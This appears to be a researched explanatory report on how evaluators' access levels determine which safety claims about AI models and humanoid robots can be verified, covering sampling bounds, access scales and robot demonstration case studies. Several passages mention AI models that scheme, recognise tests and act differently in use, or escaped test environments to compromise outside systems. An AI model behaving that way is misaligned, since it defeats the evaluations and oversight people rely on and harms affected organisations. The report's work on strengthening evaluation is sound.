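# How evaluator access to a system shapes which safety claims can be independently verified

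## Kinds of safety claim and levels of access

Companies that build robots, self-driving cars, medicines and artificial intelligence (AI) models make public claims about how safe and capable these products are. An independent evaluator is a person or organisation outside the company that checks such claims, for example a university laboratory, a regulator or a specialist testing firm. Evaluators can buy many products and test them. But if a robot is not yet on sale, an AI model is available to customers only over the internet, or a drug's trial records are held by its maker, evaluators depend on what the company lets them see and do. This is called access, and it largely determines which claims they can confirm or refute. AI models get less independent checking than consumer products, company accounts and food supply chains, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues,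 2026).

### Five claims in one sentence

Suppose the maker of a household robot says, "Our system is safe." No test can confirm this claim as stated. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026), a guide to the written arguments developers use to justify deploying a system, treats such a general claim as a placeholder for more specific ones. The robot maker could mean at least five different things.

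A claim that a robot can load a dishwasher may mean that it has done so at least once, in a stranger's kitchen, without breaking anything. This is an existence claim, and one genuine instance confirms it. Thirty-nine failed attempts beforehand would badly undermine a claim about reliability, but they don't affect this one. Proof that a person moved the arms by remote control, which engineers call teleoperation, would rule out that instance without showing that the robot is incapable. Complete records can refute a claim that a system *has* done something, but a claim that it *can* is much harder to refute, because a more skilful operator might have succeeded where the evaluator failed. Testers of AI models use the term elicitation for the effort to get a model to show the most it can do.

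A rate claim states how often something happens, such as that the robot drops fewer than one dish in a thousand. To check it, the evaluator needs counts of failures and trials, in the same unit and under the conditions of ordinary use. A large enough sample with few enough failures confirms the claim, and a sample with more failures than the stated rate could plausibly produce refutes it. Companies often publish too little for an outsider to do either. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, reviewed nine safety disclosures from AI developers and found only one result that gave exact counts of both failures and trials for a rate of harmful answers. Published counts can also be in the wrong unit. Anthropic, an AI company, reported for its older model Claude 2 that 4 of 328 test prompts drew a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But it had sampled five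 responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. An outsider therefore cannot work out the rate per response, which is the one that matters to users.

An absence claim is a claim that a system never does a certain thing or is unable to do it, such as that a robot never closes its hand on a person's fingers. For AI models, these claims are usually about dangerous abilities, such as giving useful help with a biological weapon. One reproducible instance refutes an absence claim, while tests that find no instance can support it but cannot prove it.

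The maker may also be relying on an identity claim, that the robot the evaluator tested is the same as the robots in customers' homes. Someone with copies of both robots' software can compare them directly. For an AI model, the comparison has to cover more than the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because filters, hidden instructions and connected tools also shape what a user gets. A difference in any of these means the two systems are not strictly identical. Since companies update their products constantly, it is often more useful to ask whether the difference affects what the test measured.

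Finally, a process claim is about the company's conduct, for example that engineers tested every software update on fifty robots before releasing it. Test logs, code and staff interviews would confirm this claim if they agreed with one another, and a single update released without a test log would refute it. The robot's behaviour is weak evidence either way, since a firm that skipped its tests can still produce a well-behaved robot.

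Real claims mix these kinds. Apollo Research tests AI models for deceptive behaviour. Its *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer must be able to make about subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine the systems that align and control it. The first, that training did not reward subversion, is a process claim. The second, that strong tests suggest no tendency towards it, is a carefully worded absence claim. The third, that no model ever attempted it during use inside the company, is also an absence claim, but it covers a finite past, so complete logs could in principle settle it if the person reading them would recognise an attempt. The fourth, that the developer would detect subversive reasoning, becomes a rate claim once someone plants examples and counts how many the monitors catch.

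Sorting claims in this way guards against the common mistake of using evidence for a narrow claim to support a wider one. In *Validating Claims About AI*, Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025) advise policymakers to ask what a company claimed, what was tested, and whether the two match. Their example is GPQA, a respected set of science questions, which they found being used to support much wider claims about reasoning.

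### Levels of access

At a demonstration, the company chooses the task, the room and the camera angle. A viewer who can rule out teleoperation and editing may be able to confirm that the system can do the task (an existence claim), but not how often it succeeds.

Published outputs allow a slower and closer look, though how much it reveals depends on the output. According to Tech Policy Press' *AI systems are getting more powerful*, an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and theoretical computer science and included proofs that a computer can check. Anyone can download the proofs and verify them in minutes. This fully confirms an existence claim without access to the model. It doesn't show how many other problems the model failed on, and few outputs outside mathematics can be checked so decisively.

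Under black-box access, the evaluator chooses the inputs and sees only the outputs. This definition and the ones that follow come from *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024). *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) also counts as black-box access the use of checkpoints (versions saved during training), variants not trained to refuse harmful requests, and models with their safety filters switched off. It includes a view of the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it answers, as well. These extras help an evaluator to tell a model that will not do something from one that cannot. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access should be the minimum in any audit because it gives concrete evidence about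 the particular system under audit.

Grey-box access adds some internal signals, commonly log-probabilities, which measure how likely the model was to produce each piece of text. If a model gives a forbidden word a 1 in 100,000 chance at some point in an answer, the log-probability shows this immediately, while a black-box tester would need about 100,000 samples to see the word once. Casper and colleagues list fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples, as a white-box technique, while Charnock and colleagues count ordinary fine-tuning as grey-box. The grey-box label suits current practice better, since companies have sold fine-tuning through their public interfaces for years.

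White-box access lets an evaluator examine the whole model, including its weights, its internal activity as it runs, and its gradients, which show how small changes would alter its output. The evaluator can then investigate why the model behaves as it does, as well as how it behaves. Casper and colleagues give the example of a model that might flatter its users' politics. A black-box tester can only collect conversations and look for flattery, while a white-box tester can also check whether the model's internal activity distinguishes conservative users from liberal ones. If it does not, that is stronger evidence that this sort of flattery will not occur. They also describe an intermediate arrangement, "de facto" white-box access, in which the evaluator may run any analysis on the company's servers but may not copy the weights.

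Owning a copy of a model is a further right, and Casper and colleagues list copying weights separately in their table of techniques. An evaluator who owns a copy can keep that version unchanged, repeat a test a year later, and ask questions that the company never sees. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that evaluators also have secrets to protect, chiefly test questions that lose their value once developers know them. However, a copy of last year's model can't establish which model the company is running this year.

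Evaluators may also have access to documents, training data, code, logs and interviews with staff. Casper and colleagues call this outside-the-box access, and it varies independently of access to the model itself. In their table, a person with full white-box access still cannot assess the training data or the developer's methods, and a person with only outside-the-box access cannot query the model. For example, someone who downloads a model's weights can study its every calculation without knowing whether the company monitors how its own staff use it. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) makes this point about risks that arise inside AI companies before release, many of which depend on whether monitoring covers every use of a model and on how the company responds to a warning. The fullest current form of outside-the-box access is the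 embedded assessment. Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026), in *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, describe it as employee-like access to a developer's internal systems, staff and documents, and report that the heads of leading AI companies have recently committed to it.

### The AL1 to AL3 scale

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed a shared vocabulary for tests of dangerous abilities. They separate three aspects of access: access to the model, information about the model, and time. They combine these into three access levels, each of which includes everything in the level before it.

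| Level | Access to the model | Information about the model | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, with checkpoints, variants without refusal training, chain of thought, and filters on or off | Topics in and out of the training data; hidden instructions and tools; the company's assertions about its own tests; design and performance of safeguards | At least 20 business days |
| AL2 | Grey-box: fine-tuning on the evaluator's data, control of sampling, log-probabilities, filter responses | Tool configurations and run-time settings; detailed description of the company's test methods | At least 20 business days |
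| AL3 | White-box: internal activity, gradients, fine-tuning towards a goal the evaluator sets, full access to the filters | Detailed breakdown of the datasets; full internal reports and transcripts; filter thresholds; rules for employees' access | More than 20 business days |

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access without defining it. Charnock and colleagues address this gap with their levels, which they match to the three standards the code mentions: best practice, the state of the art, and more innovative methods. According to them, no outside evaluator had yet tried white-box methods on a closed model.

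The scale works better as a description than as a measure of strength. The first two levels hardly differ in time, since both have a minimum of 20 business days, even though Charnock and colleagues describe AL1 as too short for designing new tests. Each level also bundles information with model access, although an evaluator can have one without the other, and Charnock and colleagues expect companies to mix levels. More of one aspect does not make up for a lack of another. For example, a backdoor, meaning hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, remains very hard to find by black-box testing even for an evaluator who has the whole training dataset.

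The four AI Assurance Levels of Brundage and colleagues grade how much confidence an audit's conclusions deserve, not how much access the auditors have. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. At the highest, they can rule out material deception by the company, though Brundage and colleagues think this is not yet feasible.

### How much a clean test record can show

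An evaluator with black-box access learns by sampling, and sampling has a limit that can be calculated. Let p be the true chance that the system fails on any one trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − p, and if the trials are independent it passes n of them in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. Suppose that all n trials were clean. To find how high p could still be, look for the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5 per cent chance:

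(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3.0. For small p, ln(1 − p) is very nearly −p, and so

p ≈ 3/n

The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is 3/n. Any higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95 times in 100. This does not mean that the true rate is 3/n, or that there is a 95 per cent chance that it is lower.

An evaluator needs about 3,000 trials without a failure (2,995 by the exact formula) to bound the failure rate at 1 in 1,000. A bound of 1 in a million requires about 3 million, which would take a robot attempting one task a minute, day and night, almost six years. For fatal car crashes, which are counted per mile, the same calculation gives hundreds of millions of miles.

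Medical researchers have used this "rule of three" for decades. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975. *Real world safety of methoxyflurane analgesia in the emergency setting*, a study of an inhaled painkiller, was planned with 1,250 patients. If none of them had developed liver damage, the study could have shown only that the rate was below 2.4 per 1,000. With very small samples, the approximation is rough and the bound is loose. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for evaluating AI, reports 0 errors of a certain kind in 20 components and claims only that the error rate is below 13.9 per cent, whereas the rule of three would have given 15 per cent.

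If one failure turns up in n trials, the upper bound on the failure rate rises from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. A company can still support a claimed rate of 1 in 1,000, but it needs about 4,700 trials instead of 3,000. In contrast, a single failure disproves an absence claim, such as the claim that the robot never crushes a finger. Failure-free trials cannot establish an absence claim, because the bound of 3/n shrinks as n grows but never reaches zero. More generally, Casper and colleagues argue that without further assumptions, a finite number of queries cannot guarantee anything about a black-box system.

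Kaur uses the same mathematics to argue that clean tests still have value. AdvBench, a widely used set of 520 harmful requests, would miss a failure rate of 1 in 100 less than 1 per cent of the time, so a clean result is strong evidence against a rate that high. But a model that fails once in 1,000 prompts would still show no failures on AdvBench 59 per cent of the time. The value of a clean result therefore depends on how rare the harm is, and no practical set of fixed questions is large enough to test for the rarest and worst harms.

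A skilled evaluator can avoid part of this problem. The 3/n rule applies to the rate at which the chosen procedure elicits failures, and a better procedure elicits them more often. Kaur compares a fixed question set with an expert campaign that would succeed against 90 per cent of unsafe models and only 10 per cent of safe ones. One failed campaign is as strong a sign of safety as about 4,400 prompts that elicit no failure, when the harm they target has a rate of 1 in 1,000. These figures are illustrative, and an evaluator can establish the 90 per cent only by running the same campaign on a model known to have the dangerous ability. A hundred probes within one campaign also count as one trial, because each builds on the last. Greater access, such as fine-tuning or a model with its filters off, lets the evaluator search harder, which makes a failed search better evidence of safety.

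### Where limited access breaks the calculation

The derivation assumed that the trials were independent, that they represented real use, and that someone would notice a failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of treatments, tells reviewers who read that a drug "was safe" to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm, how many patients they followed, and for how long. Limited access can make each of these assumptions false without the published figures showing it.

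When the vendor chooses the trials, the bound on the failure rate applies only to trials of that kind. Three thousand failure-free runs in a tidy show kitchen put no limit on failures in a cluttered one. AI test prompts can differ from real use even when outsiders write them. Kaur compared two standard sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real queries from ordinary users and found the test prompts about three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. The test prompts may be closer to what attackers write, but there is no large public collection of real attacks to compare them with. Trials can also repeat each other. If an evaluator writes 25 variations on each of 120 ideas, even a mild correlation within each group (0.1, in one of Kaur's examples) makes the 3,000 prompts only as informative as roughly 880 independent ones, which loosens the bound from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 290.

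A system may also recognise that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) warns that an AI model capable of deception and aware of being under evaluation could look harmless in tests and act differently once in use. Evaluation awareness is a worse problem than a biased sample because more trials do not dilute it. Three thousand clean results would measure only how the model behaves when it recognises a test. This also weakens the case for black-box access as a sufficient basis for audits. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes black-box results as guaranteed to be faithful to a system's behaviour in practice, but that guarantee does not hold for a model that can tell testing from use.

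The bound applies only to the version tested, so every rate claim about a product in use also depends on an identity claim, that the product is still that version. Charnock and colleagues point out that a model can change considerably during a 20-day evaluation before release, and Brundage and colleagues estimate that an accurate audit finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions no longer hold. An evaluator with only black-box access may not know that the system has changed.

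### What the evaluator sees and what a reader can check

An evaluator's deep access does not give the public anything to check, because the public usually gets only a report. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) draws this distinction in its title. Brundage and colleagues propose sending full audit reports to a company's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators, while everyone else reads a summary or a redacted version. An evaluator could therefore confirm a process claim beyond reasonable doubt, and a reader would still have only the evaluator's word for it.

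Sometimes the reader is further removed from the evidence. Charnock and colleagues mention an evaluation in which OpenAI attested to METR, a non-profit evaluation group, that METR's findings did not contradict the company's internal results. METR was relying on OpenAI's word, and readers of METR's report also rely on METR to have relayed it accurately.

Evaluators have begun to ask for the right to disclose the conditions they work under. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than a hundred signatories, calls for openness about methods, findings, the nature of the access and the terms of the work. It also rules out any payment that depends on what the evaluator finds. In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a four-month pilot inside OpenAI, which agreed that the evaluators may publicly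 explain the conditions and limits of their work. A reader who knows who picked the trials, how many there were and which version they covered can judge how much weight a clean result deserves. The reader may still be unable to repeat the test, sometimes because of the company's restrictions and sometimes because the evaluator withholds its questions to avoid having to write new ones for the next model.

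OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that research models had got out of their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, the computer scientist Thorsten Holz objects that nobody outside the laboratories could have discovered, reproduced or verified what happened. One incident qualifies this slightly. Tech Policy Press reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, detected and contained an intrusion into its own systems five days before OpenAI connected the intrusion to a test of its models. Hugging Face could confirm the break-in, but only OpenAI could link it to a model under test.

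## Robots shown in demonstrations but not available to test

Several companies are developing humanoid robots for factory work and housework. Outsiders have mostly seen the best-known models in videos and at company events. The NESS (2025), a site run by American sceptics, lists three ways to get a robot to perform a task: it can act autonomously using its sensors and software, it can repeat movements that engineers programmed in advance, or a person can operate it remotely, partly or completely. All three can look the same on film, so a video of a robot folding a towel may show that the software can do the task at least once, or only that the hardware can do it with a human operator.

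### Tesla's Optimus at "We, Robot"

On 10 October 2024 the carmaker Tesla held an invitation-only event called "We, Robot" at a film studio near Los Angeles, mainly to launch a driverless taxi. Investors, financial analysts and fans of the company mingled with its Optimus robots, which poured drinks, gave high fives and played rock, paper, scissors. According to PC Gamer, Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, told the audience that Optimus was "not a canned video" and that guests could walk right up to the robots.

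*Tesla Optimus Bots were remotely operated at Cybercab event* (2024), a Bloomberg report carried in The Star, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter who said that Tesla employees stationed elsewhere oversaw many of the robots' interactions with guests. The robots walked under their own control. Musk had asked for them only about three weeks before the event, which one source said was too late to get the software ready. Musk did not mention remote operation in his webcast remarks, although one video posted online appears to show the robot bartender saying it was "assisted by a human". The NESS (2024) adds that Tesla apparently never said explicitly that the robots were fully autonomous.

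The event showed that the robot's arms and hands can pour a drink when a person guides them. If Bloomberg's sources are right, it also showed that the software could keep the robots walking at a party. It did not show that the software could serve the drink. Attending in person helped little, because guests could touch the robots but could not see what was controlling them. Gene Munster, an investor who attended, later said he had been "fooled". The event also produced no count of attempts and failures, and guests could not tell from a high five how hard the arm could hit someone.

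Tesla's later claims have been more explicit but no easier to check. In October 2025 Musk wrote that footage of Optimus practising martial arts showed "AI, not tele-operated" movement, according to Fortune (2025), which reported this after a robot fell at a demonstration that December. In July 2026 he said that Optimus was in production at Tesla's factory in Fremont, California, and that other companies' popular humanoid videos were either scripted or remotely controlled (IT之家, *马斯克：当前网络爆红的人形机器人演示都是远程遥控或剧本*, 2026). In November he promised an authentic demonstration within a month or two. He now expects Tesla to build a useful Optimus at scale in the last quarter of 2027, but has not said how many robots it will build (Hale, *Musk Says Optimus Will Be Built at Scale by Late 2027*, 2026).

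### 1X's NEO and the person in the headset

In October 2025, 1X Technologies began taking orders for NEO, a household humanoid robot priced at $20,000, or $499 a month, with delivery expected in 2026. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal had already tried it. Daring Fireball's *Joanna Stern on the 1X Neo, a Humanoid ‘Robot’ Housekeeper* (2025) quotes her report that NEO nearly toppled over while closing a dishwasher and took two minutes to fold a shirt. A person wearing a virtual-reality headset was controlling it. According to Fortune (2025), NEO did none of the tasks in her test autonomously.

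Unlike many of the guests at Tesla's event, Stern's readers knew who was controlling the robot. Her test confirmed that a remotely operated NEO could do some housework slowly, and the near-fall showed that it could lose its balance. But the test included no autonomous attempts, so it gave no evidence of how well the software works or how safely NEO would behave around people without an operator to keep its arms clear of them.

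According to TBPN Digest (2025), 1X said in published answers to customers' questions that NEO "works autonomously by default" and that owners could book a company expert to guide it through unfamiliar tasks. But DroneXL (2025) reported that every task still required a remote operator. Both could be true if 1X was describing the product it planned to deliver and DroneXL was describing the prototype. In that case, Stern's test would be poor evidence about the robots that customers eventually receive.

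Unlike Stern, buyers of NEO can choose the tasks, repeat them a hundred times and press a force gauge against the robot's hand. But to measure its autonomous performance, they would also need to know when a 1X employee was connected, either from the company's logs or by monitoring the robot's network traffic.

### Figure's robots at BMW

Figure AI, a Californian company valued at $39 billion in 2025, announced a commercial agreement with BMW in January 2024. In February 2025 its chief executive, Brett Adcock, wrote that it had a "fleet of robots performing end-to-end operations" for the carmaker. Fortune reporter Jason Del Rey asked BMW what this meant. A BMW spokesman said that only one Figure robot was working at the Spartanburg plant in South Carolina at any given time, according to *Is the CEO of the heavily funded humanoid robot startup Figure AI* (Del Rey, 2025). Until some time in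 March, the robot had practised picking up and placing parts outside production hours, and it then began doing the same job during live production.

Del Rey had no access to the robot, but he could check the claim because BMW could observe the factory floor itself and was willing to describe what happened there. BMW would not say whether it had one Figure robot or several taking turns, and a company video from the end of March showed a second robot standing idle beside the working one. "Fleet" might therefore have been accurate as a count of robots on site, but "end-to-end operations" is much harder to reconcile with one robot practising one task outside working hours.

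Figure did not answer Del Rey's questions. *Figure AI CEO skips live demo, sidesteps BMW deal questions onstage* (Temkin, 2025) reports that Adcock publicly threatened to sue a publication over coverage of the BMW work. It also reports that he did not give specifics when asked at a conference that June whether the arrangement was a pilot or had commercial value.

Figure AI later reported in *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* that over the full 11-month deployment, its Figure 02 model had run for more than 1,250 hours, loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts and contributed to more than 30,000 cars. Torka's press release for BMW, *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*, confirmed the number of cars but gave the period as ten months. BMW is a business partner rather than an independent evaluator, but it knows how many cars it built, and the robot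 was clearly doing real production work by then.

Figure describes a ten-hour shift from Monday to Friday, so the total of 1,250 hours is about 125 shifts, or six months of weekdays for a single robot. This fits BMW's description of one robot working at a time. Each cycle involved three parts, which makes about 30,000 cycles at an average of 150 seconds. The required cycle time was 84 seconds, but the robot may have spent some of its running time waiting for the line.

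The published totals are less useful for checking reliability. Figure's targets were to place all three parts correctly in more than 99 per cent of cycles and to need no human interventions per shift, but it did not say how often the robot met either target. At exactly 99 per cent, the robot would have made errors in about 300 of the 30,000 cycles, but the totals are equally consistent with 30 or 3,000.

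### Figure's robots in unfamiliar homes

Figure came closer to a checkable success rate in September 2026, when it tested Helix 2.5, the AI model that controls its newer Figure 03 robot, in 30 rented homes in the San Francisco Bay Area. The robots tidied living rooms, made beds and folded towels, succeeding in 237 of 420 trials (56 per cent). A version without Figure's large-scale training on human behaviour had a 9 per cent success rate, according to 爱范儿's *Figure 让机器人第一次空手进陌生人家* (2026).

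*Figure租了30套房，让机器人挨家“考核家务*, a report from the Chinese technology company Tencent's news service, 腾讯科技, describes strict scoring rules. A trial counted as a success only if the robot finished the whole task without a safety intervention by a person. Figure had collected no data in the homes and used toys, towels and bedding that were absent from its task-specific training data, but it had trained the robots on the three tasks in other places. The trials therefore measured performance in unseen homes with unseen objects, but did not show whether a robot could do a task it had never practised.

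If the 420 trials were independent, the 95 per cent margin of error would be about 5 percentage points. But each home had 14 trials on average, and a narrow bedroom or an awkward sofa could affect several of them. Even a correlation of 0.1 between trials in the same home would widen the margin to about 7 points. A success rate also treats all failures alike, whether the robot left one toy on the floor or a person had to step in to prevent an injury.

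Figure ran these trials itself. According to *Leader spotlight* (2026), a profile of Adcock on the trade site Modern Robotics & A.I., no one has independently tested any of the company's home demonstrations. An outsider can examine the rules and redo the arithmetic but cannot test the robot in a thirty-first home.

### The lawsuit over contact force

The most serious safety claims about Figure's robots come from Robert Gruendel, the company's former head of product safety. He sued Figure on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He alleges that the company fired him in September 2025, days after his most direct safety complaints. According to Newsio (2025), his lawyers say he had warned Adcock and the chief engineer, Kyle Edelberg, that the robots "were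 powerful enough to fracture a human skull".

The complaint also alleges that a malfunctioning robot left a quarter-inch-deep gash in a steel refrigerator door, and that Figure weakened a safety plan after showing it to prospective investors, according to Particle.news' *Figure AI Faces Whistleblower Lawsuit Alleging Dangerous Robots and Retaliatory Firing*. A Figure spokesperson said the company had dismissed Gruendel for "poor performance" and would discredit his allegations in court. As of 6 December 2026, no trial had tested the allegations, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

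These allegations need different kinds of evidence, and videos of towel-folding provide almost none for any of them. A single measured hit could show that a robot can strike hard enough to break bone, and an evaluator with the robot and a force sensor could run that test in an afternoon. How likely the robot is to hit anyone depends on its software and on how close people stand. Only documents and witnesses can settle the allegation about the safety plan.

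The force tests described in the complaint involved Figure 02, according to Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*. In *F.02 Decommission* (2026), Figure AI announced on 30 September that most of the Figure 02 fleet was gone and described how it had trained robots to jump into molten steel at a foundry in Finland. It said it needed to protect its proprietary hardware and that taking each robot apart would have delayed its next model. A few remain in storage at Figure's headquarters, so anyone wanting to repeat the tests would need access to those. Testing a Figure 03 instead would not establish what Figure 02 could do, because the newer robot has different wrist electronics and softer parts.

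The table compares what each demonstration showed.

| Demonstration | Control | Failed attempts | Unfamiliar conditions | Force on contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Optimus, October 2024 | People for many interactions; software for walking, according to unnamed sources | No count | No evidence about the software | Not shown |
| NEO, October 2025 | A person throughout | One near-fall reported; no autonomous attempts | No evidence about the software | Not shown |
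| Figure 02 at BMW, 2025 | Autonomous, according to Figure | Targets published without results | One practised task at one plant | Disputed in court |
| Figure 03 in 30 homes, 2026 | Autonomous, according to Figure | 183 of 420 | New homes and objects, practised tasks | Not shown |

### Robots that outsiders can test

The Chinese company Unitree sells its humanoids, so researchers can examine them without its permission. In September 2025 the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed a weakness in the wireless set-up of several Unitree models that could let someone nearby take control of a robot. The security firm Alias Robotics separately reported that Unitree's G1 humanoid was sending data to outside servers without notifying its owner. No stage demonstration would have revealed either problem. Other researchers can check such findings on their own robots if the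 software version is the same.

RoboArena (Atreya, Pertsch and colleagues, 2025) shows how outsiders can compare the AI models that control robots. Evaluators at seven academic institutions used the same type of robot arm in their own laboratories. For each comparison, an evaluator chose a task and a scene, ran two models in turn without knowing which was which, and recorded which did better. A statistical method combined these preferences into a ranking, much as chess ratings combine the results of individual games. The study covered seven models and more than 600 paired comparisons, an average of nearly 30 for each possible pair.

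The blinding prevents evaluators from favouring a model they like or helped to build. Letting each laboratory invent its own tasks makes it hard for a developer to prepare for the test. Because the laboratories own the arms, a developer only has to provide a working control model. The design is limited for safety purposes because a ranking can show that one model is better than another even when both are unreliable, and results from a fixed arm on a table are weak evidence of whether a walking humanoid will fall on someone.

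### What makes a demonstration stronger evidence

Most humanoid robot companies will not let evaluators test their robots, but they could still make their demonstrations more informative. Suppose a company invites an evaluator to watch its robot clear a table.

A developer demonstrating a robot should first disclose what controls it, in a way that the evaluator can check. If the software runs on board, the evaluator can switch off the robot's wireless connections. If the robot carries on, a remote operator is not guiding it. By comparison, viewers of the martial arts footage have to take Musk's word that it showed AI.

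A disconnected robot could still be repeating programmed movements, so the evaluator should choose the task, or at least change it without warning. Musk proposed a test like this on 18 November 2026, when he said that a typical humanoid might fail to find an apple if someone moved the table it was on. Five days later, Adcock posted a 41-second video in which a Figure 03 picked up an apple, then found it again after a person moved the table. This was better evidence than a routine Figure had designed itself, but Figure had five days to prepare and chose the room, the table and the recording to publish. An evaluator who was present could have made a change that Figure had not prepared for, such as putting the apple on a chair.

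The company should also say how many attempts it made. Suppose a robot succeeds only 20 per cent of the time. The chance that it fails ten times in a row is 0.8^10, or about 11 per cent, so a company that films ten attempts has an 89 per cent chance of getting at least one good video. A single successful clip without the number of attempts is therefore compatible with a very unreliable robot. If the company had committed in advance to publishing its first attempt, one success would be somewhat stronger evidence, but this robot would still succeed one time in five. Ten successes in ten attempts would be much more convincing, because the same robot would achieve that in only about one in ten million sets of ten attempts.

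An unedited recording lets viewers count the failures themselves. In June 2025, after skipping a live demonstration, Figure released 60 minutes of continuous footage of a robot sorting packages, according to Longport. This ruled out cuts, but the company could still choose which hour to publish. A livestream removes most of that choice. In May 2026, Figure broadcast its robots sorting packages for more than 24 hours, and Adcock said they had handled over 30,000 with "zero failures", according to Humanoid Guide's *Figure AI humanoids demonstrate 24-hour sorting in livestream*. If every error counted as a failure and the packages were independent trials, the rule of three would put the failure rate below about 1 in 10,000. That estimate would apply only to this task on a line at Figure's own headquarters. A longer recording also could not rule out remote operation, which many viewers suspected,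 as IEEE RAS's *Robots in Society, Business and Culture* (2026) noted.

An unannounced visit tests whether the robot performs as well when nobody has prepared for an audience. Figure's previous model, Helix 02, needed training data from the place where it would work, according to 爱范儿, so a few days' notice could have changed the result. A visit can also check claims about deployment. A visitor to the Spartanburg body shop during production hours in February 2025 would have found no Figure robot loading parts.

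These conditions help the evaluator and the public to different degrees. Anyone can count dropped packages in a complete recording, but only someone in the room can disconnect the robot or move the apple to a chair. None of the conditions lets the evaluator measure how hard the robot hits, which requires a force sensor and permission to let the robot strike the sensor.

### Why companies keep prototypes to themselves

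Adcock has said that taking robots to events is "a huge waste of time" because the staff who accompany them could be working in the office, according to Longport. Two competitors, Agility Robotics and Boston Dynamics, brought robots to the same conference. Events do take time from a small engineering team, but having an evaluator visit the company's own laboratory would save most of that time.

Trade secrets are another concern. Figure cited its proprietary hardware when it destroyed the Figure 02 fleet. According to Poulson (2024), in *$2.6 billion AI-powered robotics company hired two law firms*, Figure's lawyers also invoked confidentiality in March 2024 to demand that a journalist remove material from a blog post. Secrecy is a good reason to stop an outsider from opening up a robot, but a much weaker reason to refuse a test in which the outsider only sets tasks and watches, since a public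 video already shows the robot from the outside.

Prototypes can also be unfinished and dangerous. Bloomberg's source said Tesla used remote operation at its event because the software wasn't ready, and The NESS points out that a heavy robot can injure someone just by falling over. These problems justify keeping strangers at a distance, but they also give outsiders more reason to want force and stability tests before the robots go into homes. 1X, by contrast, put NEO on sale early, partly to collect training data from customers, according to TBPN Digest.

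### Safety standards for humanoid robots

No established international standard covers humanoids specifically. The closest are two from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). ISO 10218, revised in 2025, covers industrial robots and includes limits on the force and pressure of contact with people. ISO 13482, from 2014, covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that work around the home. Neither was written with two-legged robots in mind. The usual way to make an industrial robot safe in an emergency is to cut its power, but a humanoid that loses power while standing may fall on someone nearby.

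In 2025 an ISO working group was drafting ISO 25785-1, a standard for robots that have to balance actively to stay upright. It concerns industrial workplaces, so it would not by itself cover a robot such as NEO in a home.

ISO standards set out what a robot must do and how to verify it, but a manufacturer can usually carry out the checks and declare the result itself, unless a law or a customer requires an outside test. The European Union's new machinery regulation, due to apply from January 2027, will require an outside body to assess machinery in which a self-evolving machine-learning system performs a safety function, such as detecting a person and stopping an arm. A humanoid that uses machine learning only to fold towels, and relies on conventional electronics to limit its force, could fall outside that requirement.

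## Withheld AI models judged by their published outputs

Outsiders can check a written mathematical proof even if a company withholds the AI model that wrote it, because the proof contains everything that bears on whether it is correct. A video of a robot, by contrast, omits most of what an evaluator needs to know. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 mathematics manuscripts from a model that nobody outside the company could use. The manuscripts reported solutions or progress on 372 open problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026).

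OpenAI began training the model on 28 August. By 21 September it had announced, in *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*, that the model had resolved more than 100 long-standing problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that, of the 372 problems in the October total, OpenAI claimed full solutions to 63 per cent, or about 234, and solutions to special cases of another 27 per cent.

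### How a proof checker works

Many of the manuscripts came with code for Lean, a programming language and proof assistant (Taylor, 2026, *Lean for the working mathematician*). An author first writes the theorem in Lean, using definitions that usually come from a shared library called Mathlib, and then writes the proof. A small core program, the kernel, checks the proof and accepts it only if every step follows from the axioms, the definitions or results it has already accepted.

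The kernel applies the same rules to every proof, whether it came from a famous mathematician, an unreleased AI model or a fraud. Anyone with the files can run the kernel on a computer that the author has never touched, so for this one kind of claim, a member of the public can do the same check as an evaluator inside the company.

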